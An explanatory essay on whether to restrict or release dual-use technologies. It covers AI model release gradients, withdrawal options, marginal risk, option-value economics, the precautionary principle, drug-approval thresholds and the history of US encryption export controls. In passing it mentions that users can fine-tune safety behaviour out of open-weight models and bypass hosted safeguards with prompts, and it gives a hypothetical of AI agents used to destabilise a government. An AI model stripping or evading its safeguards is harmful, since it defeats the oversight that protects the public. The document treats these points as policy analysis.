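# Holding back or releasing powerful technologies: the benefits lost by restriction and the harms that cannot be undone

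## What it means to contain a technology, and the two ways to get it wrong

GPT-Rosalind is a language model that the AI company OpenAI built for research in the life sciences, including medicinal chemistry and genomics. During 2026 OpenAI widened access to it several times without opening it to everyone. On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended access to developers the company had vetted and to US government partners working on defence against biological threats. On 11 September, an update to *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) made the model available worldwide to eligible organisations through a trusted-access programme. A month later, *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* offered sponsored access to laboratories that qualify. OpenAI chose who could use the model because one that can help a drug company plan experiments may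 also help someone who wants to make a pathogen.

Technologies like this are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The Haber process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, is an older example. It gave farmers cheap fertiliser and gave Germany explosives in the First World War. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) points out that AI is dual-use in two ways. People can use a model for harm directly, or they can first modify one that was built only for good purposes.

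Containment is any limit that a developer or government puts on who can use a technology, which of its capabilities they can use, or when. It is too narrow when it allows preventable harm because it leaves out people, capabilities or periods it should have covered. It is too broad when it blocks more use than the avoided harm justifies.

A single limit can be both too broad and too narrow. Shevlane describes DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried that its replies were often offensive or biased. They published the model but held back the code that produces text. This restricted too many capabilities, because without that code the chatbot couldn't produce even harmless conversation. It also restricted too few people, since anyone willing to search could find replacement code online and use the full chatbot. Making the limit stricter or looser would not have fixed this, because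 the makers had put it in the wrong place. Shevlane concludes more generally that no amount of how-to information a developer can disclose will enable only the good uses.

### The steps of release for an AI model

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Whoever has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so most of what a developer can do after release depends on where the file is kept.

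*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API (which lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code as well as the weights. Staged release fits awkwardly here because it is a path through the other levels, with time to learn between steps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out of its seven-level scale. Four steps are enough to show what a developer can still monitor, change or withdraw.

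When a model is kept for **internal use only**, the developer can log every query, retrain the model overnight or delete it. Outsiders cannot use the model directly or study it, so they cannot catch flaws that the developer's own staff miss. Containment still depends on keeping the model's weights secure. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

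A developer can limit access to selected partners by keeping the model's weights on its own computers and letting a few chosen organisations send queries. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this as a first stage because the provider can update or shut down every instance with little disruption, and because a flaw does less damage when it surfaces among a few users. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model, is an example. Access can still spread beyond the chosen partners, since they share logins and screens. If partners receive the weights, the developer is relying on their discretion. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights afterwards, but Solaiman records that they leaked 12 days later.

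With **public hosted access**, the model stays on its provider's computers, and the public reaches it through a website, an app or an API. Shevlane calls the careful version of this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. People can use the tool without getting the information needed to rebuild it. Structured access requires two sets of controls. The first determines who may ask for what, how often and for which purpose. The second prevents users from modifying or copying the model, which would let them bypass the first.

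At this step, a provider can withdraw a model fully or in part. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups: blocking particular users or admitting only approved ones, capping the number of requests, removing features or filtering outputs, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. A provider can also combine them, for example by letting outside auditors keep full access while removing everyone else's ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes). Anthropic made a full withdrawal in June 2026, when it took two models offline days after unveiling them to comply with a government directive (Matt O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press, 2026).

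Monitoring is weaker than this list of powers suggests. A provider can see that someone is using its model to look for flaws in software, but often cannot tell whether that person means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the file for anyone to download. After that, it does not see what people do with the model and cannot make them install a corrected version or recall the copies. It can ask the websites that host the file to remove it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misuse but a poor one against motivated actors, who can find a copy elsewhere. Users can also train the safety behaviour out of the model, and licence terms do not stop people who are willing to break them.

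Publishing the file does not enable everyone to use the model, though. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish release from access, meaning the hardware, money and skill people need to use what a developer has released. They calculated that running the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took at least eight specialised processors, worth about $200,000, even at reduced numerical precision. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat window may reach more malicious people of modest skill than an open model that needs such hardware. Actual scope can therefore differ a good deal from the scope a developer announces.

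Critics of hosted access usually complain that it concentrates power in the few companies that run the servers. Shevlane replies that open release lets each user use the technology freely but gives them no say over how others use it. He suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. His answer depends on the quality of that outside governance, and it doesn't address the complaint where a company decides alone.

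### Three things that may or may not be reversible

People debating whether a decision is reversible often fail to distinguish between the release, the harm and the restriction. A release is reversible if the developer can end access. A harm is reversible if someone can repair the damage or end the exposure. A restriction is reversible if the developer or government can lift it later and recover the benefits lost while it was in place.

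Whether a release can be reversed is a separate question from whether its harm can be. Suppose a hosted model gives a user workable instructions for making a pathogen. The provider can close the account within a minute, but the user keeps the instructions, and nobody can undo deaths in an outbreak. Suppose instead that a developer publishes the weights of a model whose worst use turns out to be clumsy spam. Nobody can recall the file, but mail filters can deal with most of the harm. When people use open models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, neither the release nor the harm can be reversed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that many prominent image generators run on a phone or laptop, so people will go on making such pictures with the models already released, however well developers protect the next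 ones. The person in the pictures cannot get every copy deleted.

A developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back released weights, so restriction looks like the safer choice. Waiting therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But lifting a restriction later cannot undo the harm done by the delay, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug that the model might have helped a laboratory develop. Restrictions can also become hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments acting too early may entrench measures that do not work.

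### Forgone benefit and marginal risk

Forgone benefit is the good a technology would have done had it been available sooner or to more people. For example, a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company's servers cannot use a model to read those records if the model is available only as a hosted service. Any illnesses the model would have caught are a forgone benefit. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report for an illness that a doctor might have caught earlier.

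Some approaches to release leave out the benefits lost by restriction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours releasing open weights in tiers according to tested safety, and concludes that a developer must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely. On its face, this rule means holding back any model that fails the test, however large the lost benefit. That could be right for the worst hazards, but for lesser ones it risks making containment too broad.

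Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as low for a language model that repeats biological facts already on Wikipedia, but considerable for an open image model tuned to a particular person's face. People could already make altered sexual images with Photoshop, but the tuned model lets people with no skill make them too.

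Kapoor and colleagues reach such judgements in six steps. An assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without the new model, describes the defences already in place, gives evidence that the model adds risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. The result depends heavily on the baseline. A published model may add a lot of risk compared with a web search but very little compared with a hosted model whose safeguards anyone can bypass with prompts. Kapoor and colleagues say the method cannot settle a release decision by itself, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by not releasing the model.

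Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date. In February 2024 the same paper rated the marginal risk of open models for automatically finding software flaws as low, on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. By 2026, according to the Associated Press story, Anthropic was warning that malicious hackers could weaponize its Mythos model's ability to find flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a comparison made on release day does not settle how much harm may follow, and it calls for the heaviest testing where an open model would exceed the best closed ones. People also dispute whether many small increases in risk from open-weight models can add up to a large one.

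### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma in controlling new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Both halves apply to AI models. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, because some appear only when a model meets real users and other systems, and because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. In their hypothetical scenario, a company raises the number of requests that users may send per hour. Automated agents that used to stall after a few minutes become practical, start-ups build products on them, and a political group uses them to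 destabilise a small country's government. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this danger. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers doing safety-critical work.

The second half arises when other businesses come to depend on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses relied on either. O'Brien, Ee and Williams expect companies to hesitate more once a model is built into many other products, because a shutdown would break those products and in some industries could lead to deaths. Hosted access extends the period in which problems are easy to correct, but not indefinitely. With open weights, the developer's direct control ends on the day of release.

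Collingridge's remedy was to proceed in small steps, keep designs flexible and make mistakes easy to correct. Biologists had already tried something similar with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from cancer-causing viruses. In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger, while the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed high-security facilities, required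 weakened host bacteria for riskier work, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment. The NIH loosened the rules from 1978 onwards as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not occur. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only modest precautions or were exempt. The guidelines restricted capabilities according to hazard and could be revised over time, but they did not bind everyone doing the work. They applied to laboratories with NIH funding, while compliance was voluntary for private companies. The hazards also proved smaller than Berg's group had feared, so the episode is good evidence that a regulator can relax rules that began too broad, but much weaker evidence about whether the NIH could have tightened them in time had they been too narrow.

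## Weighing a delay against a harm that cannot be undone

In 1974 economists in the United States and France found the same flaw in how governments decided whether to build irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, wrote about developing wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, wrote about a ring road through the public forests around Paris. The usual method was to estimate the average future benefit of a project, subtract the average future value of the forest, and build if the answer was positive. This ignored the fact that planners who leave the forest standing can decide again in ten years, when people know more about traffic and about what forests are worth, but lose that choice once they fell it. As a result, the method favoured building too often.

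Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the planner learns the true future benefits at the start of the second. Let D be the second-period benefit of having developed the land and P the benefit of having preserved it. An analyst who works only with averages values undeveloped land at max(E[D], E[P]), the better of the two averages. A planner who learns the truth before choosing can expect E[max(D, P)], the average of whichever turns out better. The difference is the option value of waiting:

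E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

This value is never negative, because a planner with the extra information can always ignore it and do what the analyst would have done. It also doesn't depend on anyone disliking risk. Fisher points out that postponing has value only if the planner will learn something and still be free to act on it. He admits that he used plain averages himself in the past.

A positive option value does not mean that waiting is always right. The planner still has to compare it with what the delay costs.

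### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has a technology that would do 10 units of good in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case releasing it in either period does 300 units of irreparable damage. Before the second period, the developer will learn whether the technology is harmful, even without releasing it.

Releasing now brings 20 units of benefit and an expected harm of 0.05 × 300 = 15, for a net value of 5. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit, but the developer then releases the technology only if it is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is more than releasing now.

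An analyst working with averages would miss the value of waiting. On today's information, a release in the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the analyst would see no reason to keep that option open. They would compare 5 for releasing now with 0 for never releasing, and release. Waiting is worth 9.5 units entirely because the developer can decide after learning the truth. With these benefits and this harm, waiting is better than releasing now whenever the chance of harm is above about 3.4%, but releasing now is better than never releasing up to 6.7%. Between those two figures, a release would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even though the developer should delay it.

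The answer changes with the assumptions:

| What changes | Release now | Wait one period | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| The developer can withdraw the release after one period, limiting the harm to 30 | 18 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Half the people who would benefit die during the delay | 5 | 4.75 | 0 |

If the developer can withdraw the release, it gets the first period's benefit of 10, accepts an expected harm of 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, and continues in the second period only if the technology is safe, which adds an expected 9.5, for a total of 18. Releasing now beats waiting even if withdrawal works much less well, as long as it keeps the harm below 200. But the developer has to be able to stop the harm, not just end access.

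If the developer learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same 5% chance a period later with half the benefit left to gain. Releasing now, valued at 5, is then better than either delaying or never releasing. A chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, accordingly treats the chance to learn as a third condition for option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A developer that shelves a model for six months without testing it gives up the benefits of those months and gets little in return.

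Most delays fall between these extremes, because tests catch some dangers and miss others. Suppose the developer spends the first period on a test that never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses the harm. Waiting is better than releasing now only if the test catches a harmful technology at least 69% of the time.

The original argument also assumed that information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning: the planner finds out what the forest is worth whether or not anyone builds the road. Developers of AI models often learn from use instead, so waiting teaches them little and a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose the developer releases to a tenth of users in the first period, and the harm is a tenth as large. The trial brings 1 unit of benefit and 1.5 units of expected harm, a net loss of 0.5, but it allows a well-informed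 second-period decision worth 9.5, for a total of 9. This is the case for releasing in stages. It fails where harm does not shrink with the number of users, because one malicious person in the trial group may be enough to cause all of it.

The last row of the table covers irreversible losses from delay. The calculations already count the first period's lost benefit as permanent. The loss can be larger if people die while the developer waits, because they cannot benefit later either. If half the people who would benefit die during the wait, a safe release in the second period is worth only 5, and the value of waiting falls to 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, just below that of releasing now. The OECD chapter notes that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, such as money spent on equipment that has only one use.

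### When better information favours less caution

The developer in the example either releases or does not, but real decisions are often about how much to release. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines choices of this kind. In its models, a person makes a first choice, receives a signal about the future, revises their beliefs and chooses again. Epstein compared situations that had the same initial uncertainty but differed in how informative the signal would be.

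He confirmed that the prospect of better information always favours holding back when a choice is all-or-nothing and irreversible. Likewise, a planner deciding how much farmland to pave should pave less now if they expect to learn more later.

The result is different for a person deciding how much to save. Epstein found that the effect of awaiting good information about investment returns depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly the person dislikes risk. The person saves more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1. Spending is irreversible because money already spent cannot be saved, so saving more leaves the person with more money when the information comes and can be used. But the information also makes the future look better, which reduces the need to save for it.

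Epstein gave a general condition for whether the prospect of better information should raise or lower a first choice, x, such as the amount paved or spent. It depends on how a small increase in x changes the best result the person can expect after learning more. If that effect is a concave function of the person's later beliefs, better information lowers the best x. If it is convex, better information raises the best x, and if it is neither, the best x can move either way. This is because better information leads to more widely scattered beliefs, which lowers the average of a concave function and raises that of a convex one. When x is the amount of an irreversible release, expected learning is certain to support caution only in the concave case.

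Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, considered a substance that may prove toxic and whose damage builds up with use. A society that expects to learn more could use the substance freely until the science is clearer ("learn then act"), or cut back now in case it later finds itself with a large accumulated danger ("act then learn"). Gollier and colleagues showed that expected learning justifies cutting back early only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain, is more than twice their risk aversion. For one standard family of preferences, this means a relative risk aversion below 1. They describe such conditions as quite restrictive but plausible.

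Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, defend the older result. They argue that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so expected learning can favour flexibility even when they are not met. They also measure caution differently, by how close a choice is to the one that leaves the most freedom later, which may not be the smallest choice. By that measure, they find the genuine exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

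For AI, the dispute matters more for hosted models than for open weights. Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing, irreversible choice, and Epstein's result is clear for such choices. Hosted access can be widened by degrees, for example from a thousand users to ten thousand. A developer that expects much better monitoring next year might reasonably admit more people now, because it will then be better able to correct mistakes.

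The case for waiting also depends on who makes the second decision. *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle* models decision-makers who differ in how hopeful they are, and its analysis favours precaution more often when research is better at reducing uncertainty and when the same person decides in both periods. A developer that waits may not control the second decision, because a rival may release something similar or a thief may take the technology and use it only for harm. If theft during the first period would cause the full harm of a dangerous technology and benefit nobody, then in the worked example waiting beats releasing now only when the chance of theft is below about 31%. Competition adds a commercial reason not to wait, since the developer loses sales while everyone shares the benefit of avoiding harm. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* similarly concludes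 that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments have written a related idea into law as the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to threats of serious or irreversible damage, where "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures. A French law of 1995 similarly calls for measures at an acceptable cost. Both allow for weighing costs, but stronger versions require regulators to stop an activity whenever it might cause serious harm, regardless of the cost.

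The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because restricting a technology and allowing it both carry risks. Giving up nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Holding back a drug protects some patients from side effects and leaves others to die of their disease. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid both releasing the drug and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people find it helpful only because they notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

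Defenders reply by limiting the principle to ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery, as Nassim Taleb and colleagues do in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). Gains elsewhere can make up for an ordinary loss, so an analyst can judge an ordinary risk by its average outcome. After ruin there are no later gains to count. Small chances of ruin also accumulate. A society that takes a 5% chance of ruin twenty times has a 36% chance of surviving. A benefit that would justify a 5% chance of a bad year therefore may not justify the same chance of ruin.

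This is a good reply when only one of the choices, restriction or release, could lead to ruin. Sunstein himself accepts a special principle for catastrophes. But much depends on which technologies that principle covers. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops among the potentially ruinous ones, though many biologists disagree. Sometimes both choices could lead to ruin. A government that blocks a biological model for fear of an engineered pandemic may also be blocking the fastest way to develop a vaccine against one.

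The critics and the option-value economists agree more than their dispute suggests. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, calls the strong precautionary principle unsound, but wants regulators to consider both people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, see some economic support for precaution, but warn that interest groups can exploit missing evidence, for instance to justify protectionism.

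### How strict should drug approval be?

Drug approval is the best-measured case of the choice between acting too soon and too late. A regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error) or reject one that does (a Type II error). FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary published by a free-market think tank, argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reason to fear the first error more, because newspapers write about patients killed by a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one go unnoticed in an "invisible graveyard".

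By convention, a trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what that figure should be to minimise expected harm to patients. They arrived at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the convention, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

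An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), also titled *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, describes the method. They first scored the severity of each disease from US health statistics for 2010, adding deaths to years lived with disability and dividing by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They used this score as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. Applying the same formula to the adverse effects of medical treatment gave 0.07, which they used as the harm per patient of approving a drug that does not work. They then added the harm done by the trial itself, because participants may take a useless drug with side effects and each extra participant delays a useful drug for everybody.

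With even odds that the drug works, the expected harm is half of the following sum:

N·c₁·α + n·c₁ + N·c₂·β + n·γ·N·c₂

N is the number of people with the disease and n the number of participants given the drug. The harms per patient of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting are c₁ and c₂, and α and β are the chances of making those errors. The last term is the cost of delay, with γ set at 0.00004 for each participant. Montazerhodjat and Lo looked for the trial size and pass mark that make the sum smallest. Some of their results were:

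| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug (α) | Participants given the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Deadlier diseases warrant smaller trials as well as a less strict threshold for approval, because patients cannot wait. Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated that a conventional trial with a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works would suit a mild disease affecting about 17,500 people in the United States.

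These figures depend on some rough assumptions. A single score for prostate cancer averages men whose tumours will never trouble them with men who are dying. The calculation assumes that side effects do the same harm for every drug. The assumed odds of success matter most. Raising them from 50% to 60% moves the best figure for pancreatic cancer from 27.9% to 51.2%, at which point an ineffective drug would pass more often than not. The calculation also treats approval as final, although regulators do withdraw drugs. As in the worked example, the ability to withdraw would favour earlier approval. The main result, that a uniform standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, is more convincing than any single percentage.

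The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial results with earlier evidence. *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on the draft. Using these methods does not commit the agency to a lower approval threshold for treatments for deadlier diseases.

### Why AI release has no comparable figures

Nobody can yet do this calculation for an AI model with similar confidence. Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up how many people each disease kills and disables, but no national survey measures how much harm each of an AI model's thousands of uses would prevent. They could also estimate the harm of medical treatment from records of patients it had injured. No such records exist for the worst misuse of AI, such as an engineered pandemic.

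The tests differ too. A randomised trial compares patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, and its designers can calculate how often its result will be wrong. A safety test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers who find nothing usually cannot say how likely they were to have missed something. Attackers also adapt to new safeguards, whereas a tumour does not change in response to a regulator's decision. And drugs for the same disease are similar enough that past success rates are informative, while a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could.

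A developer can still work out how likely a harm would have to be to change its decision. That probability was 3.4% in the worked example, and it would be about 0.3% if the possible harm were 3,000 instead of 300. Telling a 3% chance from a 0.3% chance by experience would take roughly a hundred comparable releases, and about three of them would end in disaster if the higher figure were right.

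## US export controls on encryption and what they cost

Until the end of 1996, US law classified strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and bombs. An American company could sell a strong encryption program to anyone in Chicago but needed a State Department licence to sell it in Paris. The government dropped most of these controls in 2000. The years since then provide evidence of what happens after a restriction ends, which is still missing for AI models.

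Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of its history, its main users were governments and armies, and the United States relied on reading other countries' messages. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gives two purposes for the export controls. They were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they let the government inspect and influence commercial products, since companies needed permission to export them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less in the long run, and they wanted the controls to delay that loss.

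The controls covered hardware, software and technical know-how, but did not limit what Americans could buy or use at home. Abroad, banks could get strong encryption for transactions, and foreign subsidiaries of US firms could usually get a licence. Products that only checked passwords or detected tampering came under the Commerce Department's looser rules. So did mass-market software, if it used keys of no more than 40 bits to encrypt messages and 512 bits to exchange the message keys.

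### What a key length means

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 binary digits, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra digit doubles that number. If a cipher has no other flaw, an attacker has to try the keys one by one.

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this on a single $83,000 graphics computer, testing about 830,000 keys a second. Trying all 1.1 trillion would have taken 15 days, and the student found the right one after eight. Twenty years later Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, tested 515 million keys a second on graphics hardware that cost $400. At that speed, one such machine would need the following times to try every key:

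| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 36 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²² years |

A thousand of these machines would try every 56-bit key in under two days, but a billion of them would take about 21 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, roughly 1,500 times the age of the universe.

The 512-bit limit applied to a different kind of key. In the RSA system, for example, the public key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Finding them is far quicker than trying every 512-bit number, so a 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than a 128-bit message key.

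The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, and thought it was probably a political compromise.

### The dispute over the controls

The government argued that encryption hides the plans of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, quotes at length a State Department official who made this case. President Clinton's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996) added that international criminal organisations could use exported encryption products to threaten people in the United States and elsewhere.

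Software companies objected that they were losing foreign customers, who accounted for about half their sales. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad meant marketing and supporting two products, so many companies sold the weak one to everybody. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but most Americans downloaded the more convenient 40-bit version. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that users could replace, though most would not. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had weakened many products sold inside the United States, where no law required weak encryption, and the FBI told the council's committee much the same.

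The controls also prevented benefits that were harder to see. One multinational had struggled to get encryption to its customer support offices in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders then copied files there that encryption would have helped to protect. Most websites that distributed Kerberos, a program for verifying users' identities, removed its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules. This made the program less useful for verifying identities, a use the government did not want to restrict.

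Critics also said that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere. If the critics were right, the controls had little effect on the people they targeted, because those people had a comparable substitute. People make the same argument about rival AI models. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. But it had examined few of the foreign ones directly, and when the council's committee read their brochures and manuals, it found serious weaknesses. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one had a master password known to its maker. The committee did not think comparable American products were any better. Foreign companies offered hardly any ordinary office software with built-in encryption, and a government study found no general-purpose programs with it from outside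 the United States.

A determined buyer could find a substitute for restricted US encryption, but the controls still affected people who used whatever came with their computers. The major powers wrote their own ciphers, which US controls could not prevent. The controls were too broad because they covered ordinary customers, and too narrow because they missed some of the most important intelligence targets.

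The committee recommended that Congress pass no law against any form of encryption inside the country, and that the government relax export controls step by step without abolishing them, according to *NRC Cryptography Report*, a mailing-list post by Gilmore (1996). It proposed allowing the easy export of products using DES, a standard cipher with a 56-bit key, and raising the key-length limit over time. The table above shows why a fixed limit would not have lasted. The Clinton administration was unenthusiastic. Vice President Al Gore said that industry would first have to accept key escrow, under which users leave copies of their keys with a third party, according to American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption*.

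### Bernstein's lawsuit and the end of most controls

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had invented. Officials told him he needed one for his academic paper, his program and his plain-English instructions. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim about the paper.

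Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She then ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In May 1999 two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed. They objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that a case referred to the president had no deadline, and that no court could review the final decision. The rules also restricted source code on a floppy disk but not the same code in print.

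The court withdrew the ruling later that year after agreeing to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing could take place, and in 2003 Patel held that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue. The case put pressure on the government but left no binding appeals court decision that the controls were unconstitutional.

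By then the controls had changed three times. In November 1996 Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but this changed less than it seemed to. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), the order that accompanied the move, exempted encryption from that requirement. It also declared that nobody could debate foreign availability in public or in court without touching on classified information. Companies could therefore no longer rely legally on foreign availability, which was one of their best arguments against the controls.

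According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000), on the last day of 1998 the government freed 56-bit products for export and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks, medical organisations and online merchants in selected countries. The largest change came in January 2000, when the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers, usually after a technical review, and retail products to governments as well. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the bureau. The government kept its embargoes on seven countries and still required licences for other sales to foreign governments. The bureau noted companies' concern that the European Union might free its own exports, so foreign competition probably contributed to the change, along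 with the lawsuit and pressure from industry.

### How the weak ciphers survived

When a browser opens a secure web page, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. Netscape designed the first version of this system, SSL, in the 1990s, and its successor is TLS. Because browsers sold abroad could use only weak keys, the designers of SSL and early TLS included deliberately weakened "export" methods. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but removing them might have cut off customers with old software, and leaving them in seemed harmless.

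Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gave three reasons for this confidence in *Attack of the week* (2015). A modern browser and server would choose a strong encryption method even if the server still supported a weak one. People believed hardly any servers still supported weak methods. An attacker would also have to break a 512-bit key for each connection, which seemed too much trouble.

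The FREAK attack, announced on 3 March 2015, showed that all three assumptions were wrong. Someone able to intercept a connection could ask the server for a weak RSA key on the browser's behalf. Bugs in Safari, Internet Explorer and other widely used software made browsers accept the key even though they had not requested it. Many servers also reused the same weak key, so an attacker who broke it once could use it again. According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), researchers broke the weak key of the National Security Agency's own website for about $100. They could then insert content into the site, but could not enter the agency's network.

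Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports tests of every server its researchers could find that offered HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, at a public internet address. On the day of the announcement, 26.3% accepted the weak RSA keys. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 36.7%, but later scans found only 6.5%. These figures overstate the number of people in danger, because an attack also required a faulty browser.

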